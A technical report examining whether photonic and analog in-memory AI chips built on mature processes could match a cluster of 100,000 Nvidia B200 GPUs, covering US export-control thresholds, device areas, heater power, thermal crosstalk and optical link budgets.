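# Size and density limits of photonic and analog AI chips made on mature processes

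## The question, the chips and the reference cluster

Photonic chips and analog in-memory chips do the arithmetic of neural networks with light or electric currents instead of digital logic. They have entered the debate on export controls because manufacturers can make much of such a chip on older production lines, while the United States restricts China's access to the newest lines and to the graphics processing units (GPUs) made on them. Whether these chips offer a way around the controls depends on how much silicon, how many chips and how many megawatts it would take to match a large cluster of restricted GPUs.

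### Why matrix products dominate

A neural network stores what it has learned in tables of numbers called weights. A typical layer takes a list of inputs *x* and computes each output as a weighted sum, *y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, which makes the full set of outputs the product of the matrix *W* and the vector *x*. Each term in the sum takes one multiplication and one addition, together called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million MACs. The layer's other work, such as applying a simple function to each output, grows only with the number of outputs, so the matrix product accounts for most of the computation in wide networks.

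*Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a review of photonic computing, traces convolutions, linear projections and attention scores back to this one operation. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others, multiplies two matrices that are both computed from the input, so it has no fixed weights to store and is awkward for chips that keep their weights in place. The review also notes that large networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic well. Without that tolerance, an inexact analog machine would hardly be a candidate.

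### Three ways to multiply a matrix

A GPU does the sum digitally. It represents each number with 8 or 16 bits, and its transistor circuits multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The same circuits work for any weight. Each weight is loaded from memory, used in one MAC and replaced by the next, so one multiplier can process billions of different weights in a second. The energy goes into switching transistors at every step and moving data to and from memory. Nvidia's B200 runs at roughly two billion clock cycles a second, so it has to finish about 1.1 million 8-bit MACs per cycle to reach its rated speed.

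In a photonic chip, modulators encode the inputs in laser light by changing its brightness or phase. The light then travels through channels in the chip, called waveguides, past devices that represent the weights. One common device is the Mach-Zehnder interferometer (MZI), which splits the light into two paths, delays one slightly and recombines them. If the delay shifts the phase by φ, an ideal MZI sends a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light to one of its outputs, so a 60-degree shift multiplies the brightness by 0.75. A mesh of MZIs mixes many inputs at once, and photodetectors at the end turn the mixed light back into currents.

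The multiplication happens while the light travels, so Zhu and colleagues expect the energy of an optical core to grow with the number of inputs and outputs at its edge, whereas a digital chip uses energy for every element of the matrix. Light also avoids the delay that resistance and capacitance cause in long, thin wires. It moves through a silicon waveguide at 0.3 to 0.5 times its speed in vacuum, about as fast as a signal in a good electrical line, and the review calls the belief that it travels faster a misconception.

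An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance *G* of a memory cell, which measures how easily current flows through it. Digital-to-analog converters (DACs) apply the inputs as voltages *V* to the rows of an array. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current *GV*. The cells in a column share one wire, so their currents add up without any extra circuitry. For example, two cells of 10 and 20 microsiemens, driven at 0.2 and 0.1 volts, pass 2 microamperes each, and the wire carries 4. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then turns the total into bits. Since a conductance cannot be negative, designers usually represent a signed weight as the difference between two cells. The weights stay in place, which avoids the memory traffic of a GPU, but each weight needs its own cell or pair of cells.

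### Mature nodes and export controls

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process, or node, by a length in nanometres that no longer matches the size of any single feature on the chip. A mature node is about 28 nm or older. Its transistors are planar, meaning they lie flat in the silicon, and a factory can print them without the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest processes need. At about 16 nm and below, most manufacturers switched to non-planar transistors, whose channel stands up from the surface as a fin.

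An older process puts a digital chip at a large disadvantage because it gets fewer transistors and each uses more power. The disadvantage is much smaller for an optical component, because the wavelength of light sets its size and a finer process cannot shrink it far. An analog array does a multiplication in one or a few cells, where a digital circuit needs hundreds of transistors. These advantages don't extend to the converters, memory and control logic around the core, which still benefit from a better process.

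US export controls make these chips attractive to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has progressively tightened its rules on advanced chips and the equipment for making them since October 2022. In November 2026 BIS also began requiring Chinese firms to get a US licence to have Samsung or TSMC make advanced chips for them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

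In June 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the start-up Lightelligence opened a laboratory for photonic computing chips. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) described it as a strategic workaround. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important pathway to more computing power, but said the chips must overcome fundamental scientific challenges to reach their theoretical performance (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab*).

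### The reference cluster

The target for every comparison is a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and is a fair example of the chips the controls withhold. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) lists 72 and 36 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second) at 8 bits for a server with eight of these GPUs. The higher figure assumes that the chip can skip zeros in a sparse matrix. The lower, dense figure works out to 4.5 petaFLOPS per GPU, or 4,500 trillion operations per second (TOPS). AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* gives the same dense figure, and half that, 2,250 TOPS, at 16 bits.

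Power per GPU depends on how much of the system is counted. The GPU alone is rated at 1,000 W. Nvidia lists a maximum of about 14.3 kW for the whole eight-GPU server, or 1.8 kW per GPU, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives an all-in draw of roughly 1.7 kW per GPU.

The B200's area is the least certain of the numbers. TSMC makes the chip on its 4NP process as two dies with 104 billion transistors each. Nvidia describes the closely related Blackwell Ultra, which also has 208 billion transistors in total, as a dual-reticle design. A reticle is the largest field that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 mm², so two full reticles would cover about 1,700 mm². The lecture slides *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, hosted on a personal site, give about 800 mm² per die, and AnandTech lists 814 mm² for the single die of the older H100. A total of 1,600 mm² is a reasonable round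 figure, probably within 10% of the true area.

| | One B200 | Reference cluster (100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit throughput | 4,500 TOPS | 450 million TOPS |
| Dense 16-bit throughput | 2,250 TOPS | 225 million TOPS |
| Power, GPU alone | 1 kW | 100 MW |
| Power, all-in | about 1.7 kW | about 170 MW |
| Processor silicon | about 1,600 mm² | about 160 m² |
| Compute density, 8-bit | about 2.8 TOPS/mm² | the same |
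| Memory | 180 GB, read at 8 TB/s | 18 million GB, read at 800,000 TB/s |

The throughputs are theoretical peaks, and real workloads reach only part of them. The silicon row leaves out the memory chips.

The figures scale in proportion, so a 1,000 MW site could run about 588,000 B200s at 1.7 kW each, or 5.9 reference clusters.

### What makes a GPU controlled

The US control list has an entry for advanced chips under the number 3A090, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints it in full. It rests on two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

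TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of MACs per second in trillions and the bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The Bureau counts dense matrices only and takes whichever precision gives the highest result. For the B200 the choice makes no difference: 4,500 × 8 and 2,250 × 16 both come to 36,000. The second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. With 1,600 mm² the B200 scores 22.5.

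The stricter half of the entry, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. At 8-bit precision, a TPP of 4,800 equals 600 TOPS and a density of 5.92 equals 0.74 TOPS/mm². The lower band, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Neither half covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker does not design or market it for data centres.

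The entry covers circuits "having one or more digital processing units", so a purely optical or purely analog core might fall outside it. But a usable accelerator almost always has digital logic beside the core, and once a circuit has one digital unit, the formula adds up the performance of all its processing units. The Bureau's list of examples includes in-memory processors but not photonic ones.

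The area rule is just as literal, because it counts only logic dies made on "a process node that uses a non-planar transistor architecture". A chip made entirely at 28 nm has no applicable area, so its density can't be calculated and only the test on total performance clearly applies. A hybrid is more likely to be controlled, because leaving out its older silicon raises its density. Suppose a data-centre product reaches a TPP of 2,000 with a 900 mm² photonic die on an old process and a 100 mm² control die with fin transistors. Its density over all its silicon is 2, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that TPP is controlled. The Bureau counts only the control die, which gives a density of 20, so the product is controlled. Export rules have little effect, though, on a chip that a Chinese firm designs and makes in China.

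This wording dates from February 2025. The changes Morrison Foerster list in the November 2026 rule concern destinations, remote access, checks on chip factories and the repeal of an earlier licensing scheme. One of these changes requires a licence for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. About 333 B200s reach that threshold, and the reference cluster has 300 times that much computing.

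### What Nvidia may sell to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000, which is above the limit. The conditions include third-party testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to US customers.

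Korea JoongAng Daily reports that licences were issued for about 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but it is unclear how many were shipped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no public reason, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing has also restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese buyer can lawfully obtain under licence, but Nvidia is not currently supplying it.

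### Counting rules

Zhu and colleagues plotted published photonic designs against four generations of Nvidia GPUs, and several of the designs beat the GPUs in operations per watt, per square millimetre or both. The results for the photonic designs also differed from one another by orders of magnitude. They attribute this spread mainly to differences in precision and workload, and in whether the figures include the laser, converters and control circuits.

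Three rules remove most of the ambiguity. This report counts one MAC as two operations, following the industry convention that the Bureau also uses. It states the precision of every throughput figure and reports the area of a macro (one computing array with its converters) separately from the area of the whole chip or chip set.

A chip's reported compute density depends on whether a multiply-accumulate (MAC) counts as one operation or two. For example, a hypothetical analog array of 256 by 256 cells occupies 0.5 mm² with its converters and completes one matrix-vector product every 100 nanoseconds, with 4-bit inputs and 8-bit weights. It performs 0.66 trillion MACs per second, so its density is 1.3 TOPS/mm² if a MAC is one operation and 2.6 TOPS/mm² if it is two.

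The second figure is about level with the B200's 2.8, but the density drops to 0.66 for an 80 mm² chip that holds 40 such arrays and uses the rest of its area for memory and logic. Feeding in 8-bit inputs as two 4-bit halves, one after the other, cuts it to 0.33, less than an eighth of the GPU's.

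## Area and heat of an optical multiplier, from device physics

The area of a single multiplier limits compute density. A device of area *A* that completes one MAC per cycle at a frequency *f* delivers at most 2*f*/*A* operations per second per unit area. To match the B200's 2.8 TOPS/mm² at 1 GHz, each multiplier and its share of the converters and wiring would have to fit into about 710 µm², a square 27 µm on a side, which is smaller than most optical multipliers.

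### Why optical devices stay large

Photonic chips mostly use infrared light with a wavelength of 1,550 nm in vacuum. Silicon's refractive index of about 3.47 shortens the wavelength to roughly 450 nm inside the material, and a waveguide much narrower than that lets the light spread into the surrounding glass. The waveguides in *Integrated Photonic Polarization Synthesizer and Analyzer* (2026) measure 500 by 220 nm, which is typical. Shekhar, Bogaerts and colleagues concluded in *Roadmapping the Next Generation of Silicon Photonics* (2023) that silicon waveguides cannot be much narrower than 400 to 500 nm. Older lithography machines print lines of this width easily.

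The gaps between waveguides take up more room than the waveguides. Some of the light travels just outside its waveguide, and another waveguide placed too close picks it up. Designers also often leave hundreds of micrometres between high-frequency components to prevent electrical interference, according to Shekhar and colleagues. Bends also need space because light escapes from a tight curve. Silicon allows a radius as small as about 3 µm (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025, *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*), but most practical devices use wider bends.

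Modulators are the largest parts because silicon's refractive index barely responds to electrical signals. Shifting the phase of light by half a wavelength over a length *L* requires an index change of Δ*n* = λ/2*L*, which is about 0.0008 for a device 1 mm long. Moving charge carriers in and out of the waveguide can produce this change at tens of gigahertz, but the effect is so small that an MZI needs to be about a millimetre long (*Low-Power consumption Franz-Keldysh effect plasmonic modulator*, 2022). Heating the silicon changes the index more, so it works in less than 100 µm, but it is thousands of times slower.

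Lithium niobate is a crystal whose refractive index responds directly to an electric field, at speeds above 100 GHz, but using it doesn't shorten the modulator. A half-wave shift needs a length *L* = λ*g*/(*n*³*rV*), where λ is the wavelength, *g* the gap between the electrodes, *n* the refractive index, *r* the strength of the crystal's response and *V* the voltage. With *n* = 2.14, *r* = 31 picometres per volt, a 5 µm gap and 2.5 V, the length is about 10 mm, or 5 mm if the two arms of an MZI shift in opposite directions. Shekhar and colleagues found these modulators too large for applications that need many of them.

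A microring avoids the length problem by sending light around a small loop many times. *High-speed modulator with interleaved junctions in zero-change CMOS photonics* (2016) describes a ring modulator with a radius of 5 µm, made in a standard 45 nm electronic process. But a ring responds only to a narrow band of colours, so each input needs its own colour, and the usable spectrum limits the number of inputs. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues calculate that one published set of rings could serve at most 24 inputs. Rings also drift with temperature, and *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) describes the circuits that tune them as cumbersome and power-hungry. According to the same roadmap, today's large photonic chips have thousands of components, and a million is still far away, mainly because of the size of the modulators.

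A digital multiplier is much smaller than an optical one. A simple 8-bit design needs roughly 1,800 transistors, and the adder and register for the running total bring a complete MAC to about 3,000. The B200 has about 130 transistors per square micrometre, so a MAC takes up about 23 µm². Nvidia's last 28 nm GPUs had about 13 per square micrometre, so the same circuit would take up about 230 µm². Density varies across a chip, so these estimates could be off by a factor of two, but the difference in size between digital and optical devices is larger than that.

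### How many interferometers a matrix needs

An MZI mixes two channels of light according to two phase settings. An ideal mesh of MZIs loses no light, so it can only perform unitary transformations, which preserve the total power of the input. Weight matrices are rarely unitary, but any matrix can be factored as *W* = *U*Σ*V*†, where *U* and *V*† are unitary and Σ is diagonal. A chip can therefore use one mesh for *V*†, a row of *N* devices that each scale one channel for Σ, and a second mesh for *U*.

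Each mesh implements a unitary matrix, and an MZI with the right two phases turns one chosen element of that matrix into zero. An *N* by *N* matrix has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 elements below its diagonal, so each mesh needs that many MZIs to make them all zero. The elements above the diagonal are then zero too, because the matrix is still unitary, leaving only *N* output phases. Two meshes and the diagonal row need *N*(*N* − 1) + *N* = *N*² devices.

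For *N* = 128 the total is 16,384 devices, the same as the number of weights. But individual devices don't correspond to individual weights, and changing a single weight alters most of the phases. The chip's controller then has to factor the whole matrix again, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor even for a 12 by 12 matrix, according to Zhu and colleagues.

Matrices that are not square need more MZIs per weight. *The Spatial Complexity of Optical Computing and How to Reduce It* (Li and Monticone, 2024) gives the number of MZIs in the two meshes of an *M* by *N* matrix as [*M*(*M* − 1) + *N*(*N* − 1)]/2. A layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs has 78,400 weights but needs about 312,000 MZIs, or about four per weight.

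### From device count to chip area

The area of a 128 by 128 mesh depends heavily on the size of its Mach-Zehnder interferometers (MZIs). In 2020 the US photonic-chip company Lightmatter presented Mars, a chip that computes with a 64 by 64 mesh. Ramey's *Silicon Photonics for Artificial Intelligence Acceleration* lists Mars's photonic unit cell at 2,500 µm², so the 16,384 cells of a 128 by 128 mesh would cover 41 mm². *Integrated multi-operand optical neurons for scalable and hardware-efficient deep learning* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) lists a heater-tuned silicon MZI at 550 by 125 µm. A mesh of 16,384 of these would cover 1,126 mm², more than a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

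| Multiplier | Area of one | Area of 16,384 | Ceiling at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital 8-bit MAC, TSMC 4NP (estimate) | 23 µm² | 0.4 mm² | 87 TOPS/mm² |
| Digital 8-bit MAC, 28 nm (estimate) | 230 µm² | 3.8 mm² | 8.7 TOPS/mm² |
| Phase-change absorber (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues) | 500 µm² | 8.2 mm² | 4 TOPS/mm² |
| Microring weight (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues) | 900 µm² | 15 mm² | 2.2 TOPS/mm² |
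| Heater-based phase shifter (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues) | 2,000 µm² | 33 mm² | 1 TOPS/mm² |
| Lightmatter unit cell (Ramey) | 2,500 µm² | 41 mm² | 0.8 TOPS/mm² |
| Heater-tuned MZI (Feng and colleagues) | 68,750 µm² | 1,126 mm² | 0.03 TOPS/mm² |

These areas cover only the multipliers. Ramey also gives 2,500 µm² for an electronic cell and presents the photonic and electronic cells as equal in size. He doesn't say which process the electronic cell uses. It is about ten times as large as the 28 nm estimate, so it probably contains a good deal of logic besides the MAC. The whole 64 by 64 photonic core took 150 mm², almost 15 times the area of its cells.

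Converters and light sources add about as much area as the small cells. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give areas for the parts at the two ends of each channel: a DAC, a modulator, a laser, a photodetector, an amplifier and an ADC. At 1 GHz these parts take up about 0.33 mm² per channel, or 42 mm² for 128 channels. Adding the 41 mm² of Lightmatter cells lowers the density to 0.4 TOPS/mm². At 10 GHz the channel parts grow to about 0.46 mm² and the density rises to 3.3 TOPS/mm², slightly above the B200's. That figure leaves out memory and control logic, which the B200's includes.

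Each phase shifter also needs its own control signal, and the wiring can take up more area than the optics. The chip in *Versatile silicon integrated photonic processor* (2025) has 40 MZIs on 11.4 mm², or 0.285 mm² each, with 49 electrical pads about 150 µm apart along its edges. At this spacing, 16,384 pads would need about 2.5 metres of chip edge.

The alternative is to stack a driver chip on top, as Lightmatter did. But common solder bumps sit 55 µm apart, and Sturm and Moazeni argue in *Scalable Coherent Optical Crossbar Architecture using PCM for AI Acceleration* that this is too coarse for optical computing. At that spacing, each bump takes up 3,025 µm², more than a whole Lightmatter cell.

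A capacitor beside each device can reduce the number of converters. Zhu and colleagues describe a microring design in which the capacitor holds the drive voltage while a shared set of DACs refreshes the array row by row. The number of DACs then grows with *N* instead of *N*². The capacitors and their switches must still fit next to the rings.

### The power of a heater

Most meshes set their phases with thermo-optic phase shifters, small heaters beside or above the waveguide. A temperature rise Δ*T* over a length *L* shifts the phase by

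Δφ = (2π*L*/λ)(d*n*/d*T*)Δ*T*,

where d*n*/d*T* is 1.86 × 10⁻⁴ per kelvin for silicon. A well-known heater from 2014, which Harris, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient, Compact and Low Loss Thermo-Optic Phase Shifter in Silicon*, made and measured, is 61.6 µm long. By this formula it has to warm the waveguide by about 68 K for a half-wave shift. It used 24.8 mW and had a time constant of 2.7 microseconds.

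Better insulation lowers the power a heater needs but also slows its cooling. Harris and colleagues write the half-wave power as *P* = *H*Δ*T*/τ, where *H* is the heat capacity of the device and τ its time constant. In their comparison, a heater on a suspended waveguide needed only 0.49 mW but had a time constant of 144 microseconds. The product of power and time constant was almost the same for both devices, at 71 mW·µs for this heater and 67 mW·µs for the other.

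Recent heaters involve the same trade-off. *Silicon photonic modulator circuit with programmable intensity and phase modulation response* (2025) reports 3.68 mW per half-wave after removing the silicon under the heater. *Noise in analog programmable-photonic computation* (2026) reports 1.35 mW with suspended waveguides and etched trenches, made by a commercial foundry with 193 nm lithography. *Programmable Photonic Circuit for Optical Logic Operations and 2-Bit Decoding* (2025) estimates a higher 30 to 50 mW for its heaters, with a rise time of 110 microseconds.

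The heaters stay on for as long as the mesh holds its weights. An MZI has up to two of them, and the power depends on the phases that a given matrix needs. One half-wave per MZI is a reasonable average. The 128 by 128 mesh then uses:

| Heater | Power per half-wave | 16,384 MZIs | Heat over 41 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recent estimate | 50 mW | 820 W | 20 W/mm² |
| Without undercut | 25 mW | 410 W | 10 W/mm² |
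| With undercut | 3.68 mW | 60 W | 1.5 W/mm² |
| Suspended, with trenches | 1.35 mW | 22 W | 0.5 W/mm² |

The B200 produces about 0.6 W/mm² of heat. Heaters of 25 mW in Lightmatter-sized cells would produce 16 times as much per unit area, far more than ordinary cooling can remove. The same heaters would work in the large MZI that Feng and colleagues list, because the heat would spread over 1,126 mm², but the chip would then have almost no throughput per unit area.

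Heating also lowers the mesh's efficiency. At 1 GHz the mesh performs 33 TOPS, so 410 W of heating alone limits it to 0.08 TOPS/W, compared with 4.5 for a B200. The best heaters raise this limit to 1.5 TOPS/W. Heater power doesn't depend on the clock, so a mesh with these heaters could reach 15 TOPS/W at 10 GHz, before counting the power used by lasers and converters.

Changing the weights with slow heaters also takes up time the mesh could spend computing. If the product of power and time stays near 67 mW·µs, a 1.35 mW heater takes about 50 microseconds to respond. A 1 GHz mesh could process 50,000 input vectors in that time. To spend 90% of its time computing, the mesh would have to use each set of weights for about 450,000 vectors.

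### Heat that reaches the neighbours

Heat from one shifter also changes the phase in nearby waveguides. An MZI set halfway between its extremes changes its output by 0.5% of full scale for every 0.01 radians of phase error. An 8-bit step is 1/256 of full scale, so the phase has to be correct to about 0.008 radians. For the 2014 heater, that error corresponds to a temperature difference of 0.17 K between the two arms, while the heater warms its own waveguide by 68 K.

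The simplest way to reduce thermal crosstalk is to place heaters farther from neighboring waveguides. Harris and colleagues measured the phase shift in waveguides 1 to 32 µm from a heater so that designers could find the spacing for a given error. Wider spacing enlarges every cell, however, and a mesh of small cells has little room for it.

Trenches block the heat in less space. The polarization chip with 500 nm waveguides has trenches on both sides of every heater, cut through the glass and into the silicon. Undercutting also blocks heat. With the undercut heaters at 3.68 mW, driving neighbouring heaters at 30 mW had a negligible effect on the measured device. Both methods add etching steps, and the insulation slows the heaters.

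Calibration compensates for the heat that still leaks. *Resource-efficient crosstalk mitigation for the high-fidelity operation of photonic integrated circuits* (2025) calculates the temperature across a chip when one heater is on, then converts it into a phase shift for every waveguide. The controller can use this kind of model to correct the other heaters' settings. The optical logic circuit needs no model, because its controller adjusts all the heaters together until the output is correct.

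Either way, the calibration work grows with the number of heaters. *Local Variance-Based Calibration of Programmable Photonic Interferometer Meshes* (2026) describes calibrating an 8 by 8 silicon-nitride mesh, which needs 28 MZIs, inside a temperature-controlled enclosure. A 128 by 128 matrix needs almost 600 times as many MZIs, and these experiments have not shown that the same procedures work at that scale.

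### More arithmetic from each device

A multi-operand MZI divides its phase shifter into *k* short segments, each driven by its own signal. The phase shifts add up along the arm, so one device computes a sum of *k* products. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 128 by 128 core built this way would need about 127 times fewer MZIs but would be only 6.2 times smaller, because each device is a long high-speed modulator. The same reduction would shrink the 1,126 mm² mesh to about 180 mm². They calculate that plasmonic modulators, which confine light against metal and need only 15 µm of active length, could reduce the area by a factor of more than 170. Such a modulator transmits less than 8% of the light, so each optical path can include only one.

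In their experiment, a chip with four segments per device recognised 85.9% of house numbers in street photographs, against 91.8% for the same network on a computer. *Hardware-Efficient Photonic Tensor Cores Based on Differential Multi-Operand Mach-Zehnder Interferometers*, by Xu, Ning and colleagues, describes a later chip from the same university that pairs two devices and subtracts their outputs to handle negative numbers. It reached 91.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, but that task is easier, so the two chips' accuracies can't be compared directly.

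These devices reduce area but not the number of control signals, so a 128 by 128 core still has 16,384 segments to drive. Their output is a cosine of the summed phases, so the products do not stay separate. Zhu and colleagues note that this complicates calibration and training.

Another approach uses fewer MZIs but can produce only a restricted set of matrices. In a butterfly mesh, the channels meet in pairs over log₂*N* stages, as in a fast Fourier transform. For 128 channels, it has seven stages of 64 devices, or 448 in total, compared with 8,128 in a universal mesh. Zhu and colleagues report that a network built from butterfly meshes used up to seven times fewer tuned elements and reached 94.2% accuracy on handwritten digits. They also describe a chip that repeats the same weights in a cyclic pattern and needs up to 75% fewer parameters.

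Li and Monticone kept only the connections within small blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix. This cut their network for 28 by 28 pixel images from about 300,000 MZIs to fewer than 4,200. The smaller network still recognised 93.2% of handwritten digits but only 66.8% of old Japanese characters. In a larger image network, applying the method to the final layers cut the MZIs in those layers by 99% and lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 92.4%.

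These savings don't necessarily mean higher compute density. Splitting a 128 by 128 matrix into eight blocks of 16 by 16 reduces the MZIs from 16,384 to 2,048, but it reduces the weights and MACs by the same factor, so the chip is smaller because it does less arithmetic. Li and Monticone argue that GPUs often gain little from removing weights, because irregular memory access slows them down. But a GPU can multiply dense blocks without that penalty, because their memory access is regular. The tests also used small image tasks, which are weak evidence of how well the method would work for language models.

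A universal mesh for *N* channels has *N*² phases to store, update and deliver to the chip. *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026) proposes generating these phases from a smaller set of trained parameters. This saves memory and training effort, but the phase shifters still take up the same area on the chip.

### Holding a phase without power

Phase-change materials switch between a disordered and a crystalline state and hold either one without power. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume 900 µm² for a phase shifter of this kind, less than half the area of their heater. Sturm and Moazeni estimate that programming a cell takes about 100 picojoules and 100 nanoseconds. A 25 mW heater uses that much energy in 4 nanoseconds, but 100 nanoseconds is 1,000 cycles of their 10 GHz clock. They therefore propose two copies of the array, so that one can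 compute while the other loads its next weights. This doubles the area of the cells.

The material also absorbs more light. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume a loss of 0.3 decibels per device, compared with 0.23 for a heater-based device. Over a path of 129 devices, this difference raises the required laser power about eightfold. Repeated programming also wears out the material, which Zhu and colleagues see as a concern for training and other work that changes the weights often.

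Electro-optic materials switch faster. Barium titanate responds to an electric field much more strongly than lithium niobate, and in 2023 Shekhar and colleagues rated it good on power, speed and size, with its newness as the main drawback. *High-Speed Non-Volatile Barium Titanate Field Programmable Photonic Gate Array* (2026) has since demonstrated a programmable mesh that keeps its settings without power. The mesh was configured as a 4 by 4 transformation with six tunable couplers, the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 that theory predicts. The 128 by 128 matrix needs more than 2,700 times as many devices.

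Lightmatter's Mars set its phases with electric charge, which bent the waveguides slightly and took almost no power to maintain. Ramey reports that it switched at hundreds of megahertz with low optical loss, so in principle it avoided both the heat and the delay of thermo-optic shifters. But Lightmatter's later processor stores its weights in electronic circuits and uses light mainly to distribute the inputs. Zhu and colleagues attribute the change to the inflexibility of weights held in optics.

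## The largest optical matrix that loss and noise allow, from link-budget calculations

The estimate of 3.3 TOPS/mm² for a 128 by 128 core at 10 GHz holds only if enough laser light gets through the core for the detectors to read the results. A smaller core has much lower compute density, because fewer weights share the area of each channel's converters and optics. With the same component areas, a 16 by 16 core would reach about 0.6 TOPS/mm² and a 4 by 4 core 0.17, compared with the B200's 2.8. Engineers estimate the largest workable core with a link budget, which compares the light a laser emits with the light a detector needs.

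Link budgets use decibels (dB) because losses in decibels add along a path. A loss of *L* dB leaves a fraction 10^(−*L*/10) of the light, so 3 dB halves it and 20 dB leaves 1%. Link budgets give absolute power in dBm, where 0 dBm is 1 mW and 10 dBm is 10 mW.

### Losses from laser to detector

Al-Qadasi, Chrostowski and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Silicon Photonic-based Accelerators*, put the loss from coupling laser light into the chip between 0.6 and 3 dB and assumed 1.6 dB. A splitter then divides the light among *N* modulators, so each receives 1/*N* of it, a loss of 10 log₁₀ *N* dB. In the usual rectangular mesh, the light passes through *N* MZIs before reaching the detectors.

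Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026), in *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, give a loss of 0.2 to 0.5 dB for each MZI and 0.02 to 0.1 dB for each crossing, where one waveguide passes through another. With one crossing per MZI, the losses in decibels come to:

| | 4 channels | 16 channels | 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling into the chip | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Splitting *N* ways | 6.0 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
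| MZIs | 0.8–2.0 | 3.2–8.0 | 12.8–32.0 |
| Crossings | 0.1–0.4 | 0.3–1.6 | 1.3–6.4 |
| Total | 8.5–10.0 | 17.2–23.2 | 33.7–58.1 |
| Share of light that arrives | 1/7 to 1/10 | 1/52 to 1/210 | 1/2,400 to 1/640,000 |

These totals cover one mesh. A general weight matrix needs two meshes, which roughly doubles the MZI and crossing losses and adds 14 to 38 dB at 64 channels.

Splitting is much less harmful than the loss in the MZIs because the light that a splitter sends elsewhere does multiplications in another part of the matrix. Doubling *N* requires 3 dB more light but gives four times as many MACs, so by itself it halves the laser energy per MAC. The light that an MZI absorbs or scatters is lost, and each stage removes a fraction of what remains.

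If each stage loses *a* decibels and every detector needs a fixed amount of light, the laser energy per MAC in an *N*-channel mesh is proportional to 10^(*aN*/10)/*N*. This is lowest at *N* = 4.34/*a*, which is about 20 channels at 0.22 dB per stage and 7 at 0.6 dB, and it rises in larger meshes. The size that minimizes total energy per MAC is larger, because a larger mesh spreads the power of its converters and drivers over more MACs.

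Microring circuits have the same problem. *Hardware-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* (2025) models a ring-based core in which loss grows linearly with the size of the matrix, so the laser power grows exponentially. At 64 by 64, the laser uses 43% of the total power and the core's efficiency starts to fall.

### How much light a detector needs

Light arrives as photons, and a detector turns each one into at most one electron. If a detector receives *n* photons on average in each reading, the actual count varies by about √*n*. This variation is shot noise. To tell 2^*b* levels apart, the gap between neighbouring levels, *n*/2^*b*, has to be at least as large as the noise:

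*n*/2^*b* ≥ √*n*, so *n* ≥ 4^*b*.

Each extra bit of output therefore takes four times as much light, or 6 dB. An 8-bit output needs 65,536 photons, which carry about 8.4 femtojoules (fJ) at a wavelength of 1,550 nm. *Parallel convolution processing using an integrated photonic tensor core* (2020) gives the optical energy needed to overcome shot noise at 8 bits as 17 fJ per MAC, about twice as much. The B200 uses roughly 440 fJ per MAC at its peak, so if shot noise were the only limit, light would need much less energy.

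The margin is probably larger than this comparison suggests, because each output sums the products of many inputs, and those products share the output's photons. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) reports that a whole network's accuracy depends on the total number of photons rather than the photons per MAC, and that a network with more neurons can run on less light because the noise averages out. Simulations in *Netcast* (2022) put the minimum above 1,000 photons per MAC for the simplest kind of detection. Low-noise and coherent detection need up to 100 times less light from the source.

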